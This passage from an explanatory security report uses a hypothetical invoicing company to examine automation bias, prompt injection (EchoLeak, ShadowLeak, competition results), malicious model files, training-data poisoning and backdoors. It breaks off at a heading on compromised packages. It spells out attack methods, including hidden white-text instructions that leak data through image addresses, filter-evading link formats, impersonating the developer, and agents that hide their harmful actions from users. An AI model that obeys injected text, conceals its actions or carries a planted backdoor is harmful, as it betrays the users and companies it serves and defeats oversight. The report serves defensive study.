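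The company could also ask the employee to decide before she sees the recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Deciding first takes longer, so the company might require it only for large refunds.

Automatic warnings are another option. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group also saw two aids for judging how closely to check each recommendation: ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a coloured light for each case based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial did not test a false source document, and if all the models read the same false article, the light might well be green for a wrong recommendation.

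Good evidence does not help an operator who has no time to read it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of aviation, medical and military research that found people are especially likely to skip their own checks under a heavy mental load. In the tissue experiment, people under time pressure did not follow wrong advice more often, but they made larger errors when they followed it.

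If the support employee has to approve 200 refunds in a seven-hour day, she has about two minutes for each. If fixed rules settled the 160 smallest, using payment records rather than the assistant's advice, she would have about ten minutes for each of the other 40, enough to open the invoice and read the policy. The rules would need a limit per customer and a cap on the daily total, or an attacker would make many small claims instead.

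She also needs the authority to refuse a refund. RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammography study, reports Dratsch's view that people rely less on automation when they feel accountable for their own decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. But holding her accountable is unfair, and probably ineffective, if her manager measures her by how many refunds she clears and asks for a written explanation only when she refuses one.

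Refusing everything that looks unusual would also be a mistake. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their system's correct identification of it as civilian. A company can measure both kinds of mistake by occasionally adding test cases with known answers to the employee's queue, some with wrong recommendations and some with unusual but correct ones. The tests may also keep her alert. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

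## How can an attacker turn the AI component against its owner, and how often does it happen?

The false refund article contained no instruction to the assistant, and the attacker still needed an employee to act on it. In prompt injection, the assistant treats the attacker's text as an instruction, so the attack may not need an employee. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text to the model, and indirect when the attacker puts it in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. In public competitions, people have used prompt injection successfully against every leading model on offer. There is much less evidence of criminals using it for profit.

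### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer by predicting one token after another. When a customer writes to the invoicing company, the assistant's software joins together the company's standing instructions *s*, the customer's email *e* and the documents *d* that its search returned. The model then computes

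$$P(\text{next token} \mid s, e, d)$$

Any of the three can change the prediction. Developers put markers between them and train the model to prioritize *s*. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is only a tendency learned from examples, so unfamiliar wording can defeat it. Ordinary software can refuse a command because the sender lacks permission, but a language model has no equally reliable way to tell whose instructions have authority.

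In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model receives both in one sequence, so he thinks developers may never remove prompt injection completely. He suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its own.

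Many successful attacks imitate a source the model treats as authoritative. Contestants in a 2025 competition often posed as the developer and supplied new standing instructions. Versions of this trick worked on every model and every type of task, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the most successful strategy in a later competition was to imitate the model's own reasoning, as if the model had already decided to take the harmful step.

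### From a hostile email to a leak

Suppose an attacker wants the billing details of one of the invoicing company's customers, a building firm. He emails the support address with an ordinary question about sales tax. Below the question, in white letters on a white background, he adds instructions for the assistant to look up the building firm's old support tickets and include a picture in its reply, with the tickets' contents written into the picture's web address. An employee who opens the email sees only the question, but the assistant receives all the text without its colours.

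The assistant searches the old tickets, as it does for many legitimate questions. It then drafts a polite answer about sales tax that includes the picture's address. When the employee opens the draft, her computer tries to load the picture, which sends the whole address, including the data in it, to the attacker's server. Rejecting the draft won't help, because her computer sent the data when she opened it.

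This theft requires the assistant to read content from an untrusted source, have access to private data, and have a channel through which data can leave. If the company removes any one of these conditions, the theft fails. Other attacks don't need all three conditions. For example, an agent that can delete files could do so on a stranger's instructions without sending anything out.

### EchoLeak

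Aim Security found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (2025) explains that an outsider could use an email to steal data from a user's Copilot session without the user clicking on anything.

The attack got past several defences. Its wording evaded the classifier that Microsoft uses to detect injected instructions. Copilot removed suspicious links, but not links in a less common format, so the researchers used that format. They also used a picture that loads automatically, as in the invoicing example. Copilot's display blocked pictures from unknown sites, so they sent the request for the picture through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which passed the data to the outsider.

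Microsoft rated the severity of the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw before the details became public and reported no known attacks on customers. EchoLeak is good evidence that a widely sold product can meet all three conditions, but it is not a case of criminal theft.

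Researchers demonstrated a similar attack, called ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email directed the agent to find sensitive messages, add them to a web address and visit that address. The attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. Because the request came from the agent's servers, the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it.

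| Condition | Invoicing company | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | A customer's email | An outsider's email | An outsider's email |
| Private data | Old support tickets | The organisation's emails and files | The user's Gmail inbox |
| Outward channel | A picture in the draft reply | A picture, relayed through Microsoft Teams | The agent's own web browsing |

### What the public competitions found

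Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran the 2025 competition for about a month with sponsorship from AISI and several developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, contestants tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. Across all settings, they made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded.

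*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports success per user session, which gives higher figures, presumably because a session could include several attempts. Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct injection in 5.7%. When the goal was a forbidden action, the figures were 36.8% and 4.2%. Hiding an instruction in a document was much more effective than typing it to the agent, possibly because developers have spent longer training models to refuse users' requests than to ignore instructions in documents.

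The 2026 competition used only indirect injection, and attackers usually had to make the agent conceal the harmful action in its final answer to the user as well as carry it out. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. Text in a marketing email gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. The overall rate is close to the previous year's 3.4%, but the models, scenarios and rules all changed, so the comparison does not show whether agents became safer.

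Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to this kind of attack. Contestants could read the conversation so far, knew exactly which action they had to cause and saw how the agent responded, whereas a criminal usually has to guess at all of this. But the rates average over many failed experiments by people of varying skill, so a criminal who copies a proven attack could do better. When the researchers reran successful attacks on other models, the 44 that had worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

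### One attempt or a hundred

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$P_n = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If *p* is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If *p* is 0.5%, the chance is about 39% with 100 attempts and more than 99% with 1,000.

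Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for 100. This is probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works half the time in one task out of ten and never works in the other nine. The average success rate is 5%, but even 1,000 attempts on each task will break only one task in ten.

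Tests of later Claude models show the same pattern. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on tasks in which the model operates software through a screen. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, covers coding tasks. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model.)

| Model and task | One attempt | After more attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
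|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, on-screen tasks | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 5, coding tasks | 0.56% | 32.5% of tasks within 200 | 67% |

An attack's success also depends heavily on the task. In a restricted coding setting, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed. The invoicing company therefore cannot assume that a model's general score applies to an assistant that reads email.

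The success rate of a single attempt matters most to an opportunist who sends one email to each of thousands of companies. A persistent attacker cares more about the success rate after many attempts, although each failure at the target could expose him. If the target uses a commercial assistant, he can avoid that risk by buying the same product and testing his attack on his own copy before emailing the target.

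### Determined attackers and newer models

Researchers who propose a defence often test it on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a developer's rules. Automated methods generated candidate texts, scored the results and varied the best ones. More than 500 people also competed to attack the defences by hand.

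Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported failure rates near zero. One defence marks off parts of the text so that the model can tell them apart, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Both let through as few as 1% of the attacks from a standard list, but more than 95% of the adapted ones. For a Meta model that its developers had trained to ignore injected instructions, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2% to 96%.

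Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not what resources a criminal would need to break them. They did not tightly limit computing power, and in some tests their program could see how strongly a detector rated each text as suspicious. Their results suggest that an attacker would not need advanced mathematics. They found gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable. On the cases used for comparison, the contestants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

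The models of 2026 resist injection better than earlier ones. On a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that Gray Swan and its partners collected, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a larger set of 1,810 attacks. Sol's two scores differ by seven points, so Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. Astra also ran with safeguards switched on, while Anthropic tested its own models without them. Both sets consist of attacks that people wrote earlier for other models, so an attacker who adapts might do better.

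Anthropic also tested attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 simulated web-browsing tasks, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack on Opus 5 worked. However, even if the 129 tasks are typical, this result is still compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of such tasks. Anthropic, which develops both models, also chose the tasks and ran the test.

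More capable models are not necessarily safer. In the same browsing test, the more capable Claude Mythos 5 failed in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 0.93%. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's resistance to attack and its score on a difficult science test, and concluded that the developer's training methods mattered more.

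### What appears outside the laboratory

The attacks visible on the public web are much cruder. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search for phrases typical of prompt injection in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Most pages that contain such phrases are articles about prompt injection, so the researchers used Google's Gemini model to judge the purpose of each suspicious passage and then checked the results by hand.

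Most of the real injections were fairly harmless. Some website authors wanted visiting assistants to change their tone as a joke, and others wanted better summaries of their pages. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Some sites tried to keep AI agents away, including one that lured them to a page that never finishes loading. The researchers found a few attempts to steal data, including one that was plainly a website author's experiment. Several pages contained commands to delete a visitor's files, but Google thought them unlikely to work.

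The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, the number would triple in a year, but three months is too short to establish a trend, and a large percentage increase can come from a small number of pages.

The search probably undercounts skilled attackers. It covered mostly static pages and left out most social media, anything behind a login, and email, which an outsider would use to reach the invoicing company's assistant. It also looked for known phrases, while many of the attacks that got past filters in the tests by Nasr and colleagues looked like ordinary office notes. The search counted planted texts, so it does not show whether any assistant followed them.

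Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI, which also suggests that such attacks were uncommon. But its view covers more than prompt injection, including criminals' use of AI to write phishing emails or malware. Mandiant might also have recorded prompt injection cases under "other" or stolen credentials.

Microsoft said it knew of no attacks using EchoLeak, a single flaw that it fixed before the details became public. That is weak evidence of how often attackers use injections that nobody has reported.

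### Why laboratory and field differ

The simplest explanation is that criminals have cheaper methods, such as calling the help desk. As with software exploits, an injection becomes more attractive if it works on many companies at once. Suppose a criminal spends *F* developing an attack on a popular assistant and sends it to *N* companies that use it. If it works on a fraction *p* of them and each success is worth *G*, he breaks even when

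$$N = \frac{F}{pG}$$

If an attack costs $10,000 to develop, works on 0.5% of companies and earns $500 per success, the attacker must target 4,000 companies to break even. If better training cuts the success rate to 0.05%, he must target 40,000. Until recently, he would have struggled to find that many assistants with access to valuable data. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 62% of organisations were experimenting with agents, and an experimental agent may not have access to much worth stealing. Google says earlier AI systems often could not carry out malicious actions reliably even when an attacker controlled them. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents improve and criminals use AI to automate their own work.

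Poor detection could also explain part of the gap. ShadowLeak would have left little trace on the victim's side, and the 2026 competition shows that an agent can conceal what it has done. A company whose customer list appears for sale may never connect the theft with an email that its assistant read months earlier. But Google searched for the planted texts themselves, a method that does not depend on victims noticing anything, and still found mostly pranks. On the public web, a lack of profitable targets therefore seems a better explanation than poor detection, but no comparable search settles the question for email.

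Apruzzese and colleagues described a similar gap in 2022, arguing that real attackers did not compute gradients because simpler tactics worked. Prompt injection may not remain a research topic for as long, because anyone who can write a persuasive email can attempt it, and attackers can copy text that works. David C recalls that people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases and few had protected them. He fears that prompt injection could follow the same course as companies add AI to most of their software.

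### Training and filters

Training is the only defence that works inside the model, and the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests that it can help a lot. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker. In its own tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% with GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, an assistant that reads 1,000 hostile emails a year would still follow about two of them, if criminals' attacks resembled OpenAI's.

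A filter checks what the model reads or is about to do, and blocks anything suspicious. Its quality makes a large difference. In browsing tests that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's older safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, but improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic now filters both incoming text and the agent's actions, so an attack has to get past two filters.

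If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 1%. An attacker who adapts his text to both can get through much more often, and Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters as well as single ones. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who account for most of what Google found. But a filter strict enough to stop an attack disguised as an office note will also stop real office notes, and somebody at the invoicing company will have to read the customer emails it blocks.

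David C warns buyers against products that claim to stop prompt injection, particularly lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always find another wording. He also recommends keeping records of what the model reads and does. An attacker usually needs several tries to perfect an injection, so a company that sees repeated failed attempts to use a tool in its records may have time to respond.

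### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

Companies can also assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and limit the harm it can do. David C favours controls in ordinary software, which follow fixed rules whatever the text contains. He quotes the principle, from an online discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whoever supplied the information it is processing.

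At the invoicing company, an assistant answering a customer's email could then search only the public manuals and that customer's own tickets. The hidden text about the building firm would fail, because the software would not return the firm's tickets however the request was worded. The company could also display drafts as plain text, so that no pictures load, and block the assistant from contacting outside addresses. A list of approved addresses needs care, because a trusted service on the list may forward data to someone else, as in EchoLeak.

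These limits make the assistant less useful. If another customer had reported the same bug last week, the assistant could no longer reuse the answer unless an employee had first published it as an article. According to The Record, the person who proposed the rule about privileges acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

A more ambitious approach prevents untrusted text from determining which actions the assistant takes. David C names *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on preventing attacks this way. In such a design, the company decides in advance which steps the assistant will take for each type of request. A model with no access to tools reads the customer's email and fills in a short form with an invoice number and a type of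 problem. Ordinary software checks the form, fetches that invoice if it belongs to the sender, and passes it on for a reply. An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step, because the system does not take its list of steps from the email.

The email can still supply false information. If a customer reports a tax error that never happened, the model will enter it on the form. The design also works badly when the right action depends on what the text says. If a customer describes an unfamiliar bug, an engineer may want the assistant to choose its steps based on the description, try several explanations and propose a change to the code. A fixed list of steps would rule that out. The company could let the assistant investigate on an isolated machine with no customer data, credentials or internet connection, but the engineer would have to supply any other information it needed and check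 the proposed code before using it.

David C says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. For the invoicing company, that probably rules out an assistant that reads strangers' emails while it has access to every customer's records, even if its model resists 99.79% of attacks.

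## Can a model be tampered with before it is installed?

Prompt injection works on an honestly trained model, but an attacker can also tamper with a model before a company installs it, in two ways that people often confuse. One is to hide malicious code in the files the company downloads, so that it runs when somebody loads the model. The other is to change the model's behaviour by poisoning its training data or editing its weights, the tables of numbers that training produces. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats the two as separate problems. Malware scanners can look for malicious code, but a poisoned model may contain none, because the tampering changed only its learned behaviour.

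The invoicing company rents its main model from a provider. Suppose it also wants a small model of its own to sort incoming emails, and an engineer downloads one from Hugging Face, the most widely used public site for sharing models.

### Code that runs when a model loads

To share a model, a developer has to save the objects in a computer's memory to a file. Many developers do this with pickle, a format built into Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved objects. One of these instructions calls a function, and the file supplies both the function's name and its inputs. A legitimate file might use it to rebuild a table of numbers. An attacker can instead name the function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will run the attacker's command while it loads the model, before anyone uses the model. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* acknowledges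 this danger.

Formats such as SafeTensors hold only the weights and a description of how to arrange them. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, and nothing in the file can make it call a function. Other formats allow some code. For example, Keras, a popular machine-learning library, lets developers put small pieces of their own Python code inside a model. Newer versions have a safe mode that guards against malicious code, but Smith and Ingram point out that Keras still loads files from older versions without this protection, so an attacker can use an old file.

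Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, describe a real example from March 2026. An account on Hugging Face offered a file that appeared to be a language model. The model should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes. Loading it opened a connection to a remote server and gave whoever controlled the server a command line on the victim's machine. The uploader had used an old packaging method that some scanners cannot read, and the file was downloaded 108 times in three days before Ali and Case found it.

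### Why "flagged" does not mean "malicious"

Totals from scans of public sites can include harmless models. The security company Protect AI scans Hugging Face's models under a partnership with the site. Its *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The scanner flags any file that could run arbitrary code, whatever the author intended. An earlier Protect AI scan counted models that use functions able to run code, as many harmless models do.

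Ali and Case ran several common scanners on 10,000 models and checked every flagged model by hand. At least one scanner flagged 565 models, of which 8 (about 1.4%) were malicious.

| Scan | Models examined | Flagged | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, earlier scan | Over 400,000 | 3,354 | Not given |
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 4.47 million versions | 51,700 | Not given |
| Common scanners, tested by Ali and Case | 10,000 | 565 | 8 |
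| Ali and Case's own tool, spring 2026 | 105,000 | Not given | 41 |

Ali and Case's own tool loads each model on an isolated machine, runs it and records its requests to the operating system. A model counts as malicious only if it does something harmful, such as reading a password file and then sending data out. Ali and Case describe only 2 of the 41 malicious models as real-world malware, and some of the others may be demonstrations by researchers. One model that they later confirmed by hand did nothing worse than run `touch`, a command that usually creates an empty file.

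Scanners also miss some malicious files. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 56% of the 41 malicious files, and the best of the four common scanners caught 93%. Running the model to check it can also miss malicious code, because the code may wait for a certain date or work only on Windows. Ali and Case's tool found only 5 of the 8 malicious models in the 10,000-model test.

False alarms matter less to a company choosing one model than to a site that hosts millions. If the engineer at the invoicing company rejects every model a scanner flags, she loses about 6% of the candidates and can probably find another that sorts emails just as well.

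### A familiar name on someone else's model

In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a copy of Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers published the copy under the account name "Open-OSS" and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. They added a script, supposedly for loading the model, that downloaded a program for stealing passwords and other data from Windows machines.

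The copy showed more than 200,000 downloads. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* reports that it became Hugging Face's top trending item within 18 hours and that most of its 667 likes came from automated accounts. The number of victims could be far smaller than the download count, because automated accounts may also have inflated the downloads and only people who ran the script on Windows were at risk. A file format that stores only numbers would not have protected them, because the malicious code was in a separate script.

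This attack resembles help-desk deception more than an attack on a model. The attackers used a trusted name and apparent popularity to get an engineer to run a program.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. The trigger can be a word, a string of odd characters or a topic. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding training examples in which the trigger comes just before the behaviour they want, and the model learns the connection as it learns any other pattern. If somebody backdoored the email sorter, it might file every complaint correctly except those containing a certain phrase, which it would mark as spam.

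Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a collaboration between Anthropic, AISI and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and trained each combination three times, which made 72 models.

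Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured success by comparing how unpredictable the model's text was with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant noticeably damaged text. Using 250 documents produced increases of more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

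The result matters because training sets keep growing. If an attacker needs a fraction *r* of a training set of *D* tokens, and each document has *ℓ* tokens, the number of documents needed is

$$N = \frac{rD}{\ell}$$

so *N* grows in proportion to the training set. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The table compares a requirement of 0.1%, which an earlier study had used, with a fixed 250 documents.

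| Training set | Documents needed at 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | About 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | About 6 million | 0.000004% |

One person could write 250 web pages, but 6 million would require a large operation that somebody might notice. The last row assumes the pattern continues far beyond the sizes tested, which nobody has shown. Souly and colleagues suggest that the pattern held in their experiments because larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the dilution.

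The result was similar for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The researchers taught a model to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean ones or 100,000.

Anthropic says the pretraining result applies to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

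### Backdoors that make an agent act

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker could change the script at any time without touching the model again.

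Some of the poisoned text stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update, and this generally worked better than imitation conversations. One trigger was a string of ten unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could appear on the target's own machines during normal work, so the attacker would never need to contact the target.

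In the largest model, the file-path trigger worked at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.9% in the middle model and 13.1% in the smallest. The unusual characters worked for only 10.5% of requests even in the largest model. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they scored about as well as clean models on tests of ability.

So backdoors can survive clean training and cause serious harm. The poison behind these results totalled about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times the amount in the gibberish experiment. The largest model's backdoor still worked some of the time when poison made up only 0.0005% of the training data. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the gibberish experiment, but Hu and colleagues did not repeat their runs at the lower rates. An attacker might also manage the larger amount. Souly and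 colleagues cite an estimate that someone could control about 0.27% of one widely used training set by manipulating Wikipedia.

An attacker who wants to reach companies like the invoicing company has an easier option. He can download a popular open model, fine-tune a backdoor into it and upload the result as an improved version. He controls all the fine-tuning data and can check that the backdoor works before he uploads the model.

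### Can a scanner find a backdoor?

Microsoft released details of a backdoor scanner in February 2026. It relies partly on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases and tests whether they change the model's behaviour in ways typical of a trigger. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner does not need to find the exact phrase.

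*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, with no false alarms among 13 clean ones. But 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%, and even a rate of 1% would wrongly flag 1,000 of every 100,000 clean models. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well when the output varies. The scanner also needs the model's files, so the invoicing company could use it on the email sorter but not on the model it rents.

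Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a test of the released scanner on 18 models that researchers had poisoned to give biased answers on a whole type of task. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from each model contained fragments of the biased content.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of methods for finding backdoors, using about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. Three gradient-based methods never recovered the planted trigger, though they found other texts that made the models misbehave. A much simpler method tried about 24,000 candidate words or word fragments on 150 prompts each and found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A real defender who had to try every pair from such a list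 would have 576 million candidates to test, and a longer phrase would be impractical to search for. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

An attacker can also prepare a model to evade a particular scanner. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models and found part of the trigger from the weights alone in every case. When the attacker trained the model to score well on the same test, the method found neither of two triggers, and the backdoors still worked perfectly. The prompt injection defences that Nasr and colleagues studied failed in much the same way once attackers adapted to them.

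A backdoor may be easier to detect while it is active. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which a simple detector, using a model's internal signals, almost always rated triggered responses as more suspicious than normal ones. Researchers had planted those backdoors and understood them, so the detector may do worse on an unknown one.

### Which kind of tampering is more common?

Malicious files exist but are rare. Ali and Case kept scanning Hugging Face until August 2026 and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164, including two that they considered real-world malware. With the spring scan, that brings the real-world malware to four in about 329,000 models, or roughly one in 80,000. The engineer's risk depends on which model she picks. A well-known model from its original developer is probably much safer than the average upload, but a single bad upload can get a lot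 of attention, as the fake Privacy Filter did.

The evidence on poisoning cannot provide a comparable figure, because it comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves. Real cases would also be hard to count. Hub scanners look for code, so a poisoned model in a format that stores only numbers would pass. If the email sorter hid one complaint in a thousand, the company would probably assume it was an ordinary error. If an agent downloaded and ran a criminal's script, investigators would find the script but might blame a prompt injection rather than poisoning. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that few had occurred.

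Attackers have more incentive to upload malicious files than to poison training data, so malicious files are probably more common. A criminal can upload one in minutes, and it works as soon as someone loads it. Someone who poisons web pages may wait a year or more for a developer to train on them, without knowing whether the developer filtered them out.

### What to check before installing a model

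The easiest protection is to accept only formats that store nothing but numbers and refuse any model that comes with its own script. This blocks most malicious code, including the script in the fake Privacy Filter, but not poisoned weights. Some useful models will break the rule, but the engineer could load one of these on an isolated machine and save its weights in a safer format.

Smith and Ingram also recommend checksums and digital signatures. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A signature uses the same kind of key pair as a site-bound login, so anyone can check who published the file. If OpenAI signs a model and the engineer checks for OpenAI's signature, a copy from "Open-OSS" will fail the check. But a signature shows only who published a model and that nobody has changed it since. Criminals can sign their own malware, and an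 honest developer can sign a model without knowing that its training data was poisoned. Provenance attestations, which record how software was built, have a similar limit.

Knowing where the data came from helps most when the company does its own fine-tuning. If it trains the email assistant on old support tickets, an attacker could send 250 emails containing a trigger, but he would control only the emails, not the replies written by the company's staff. A contractor who supplies both questions and answers could plant a complete backdoor, so the company should check that contractor's work more carefully.

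Testing a model before use finds ordinary faults and some malicious code, but it may miss a backdoor that activates only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger appears by chance in one of every million emails, a test on 10,000 emails has about a 1% chance of including it. Even a test that includes the trigger can miss the backdoor if testers read only the model's answers. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoored agents that make a hidden tool call when the trigger is present but give the user the same answer either way.

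No check catches every tampered model, so the company also needs to limit what a bad model can do, as with prompt injection. The email sorter only needs to read an email and return a category. If it runs on a machine with no customer database, stored passwords or outgoing internet connection, a malicious file cannot send anything to its author. A backdoor could still make the sorter put an email in the wrong folder, and staff could catch some of those errors by regularly reading a random sample of emails marked as spam.

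## How do compromised packages and vendors reach AI systems?

A company installs its suppliers' code, as the invoicing company's build pipeline does every night, and gives some suppliers tokens for its own accounts. An attacker who takes over a supplier can use either the code or the tokens to reach the company. In 2026 attackers twice took over the releases of LiteLLM, a popular library that connects an application to many AI models through one interface. The project strengthened its release process between the two attacks, so together they are an unusually good test of the usual defences.

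### LiteLLM in March 2026

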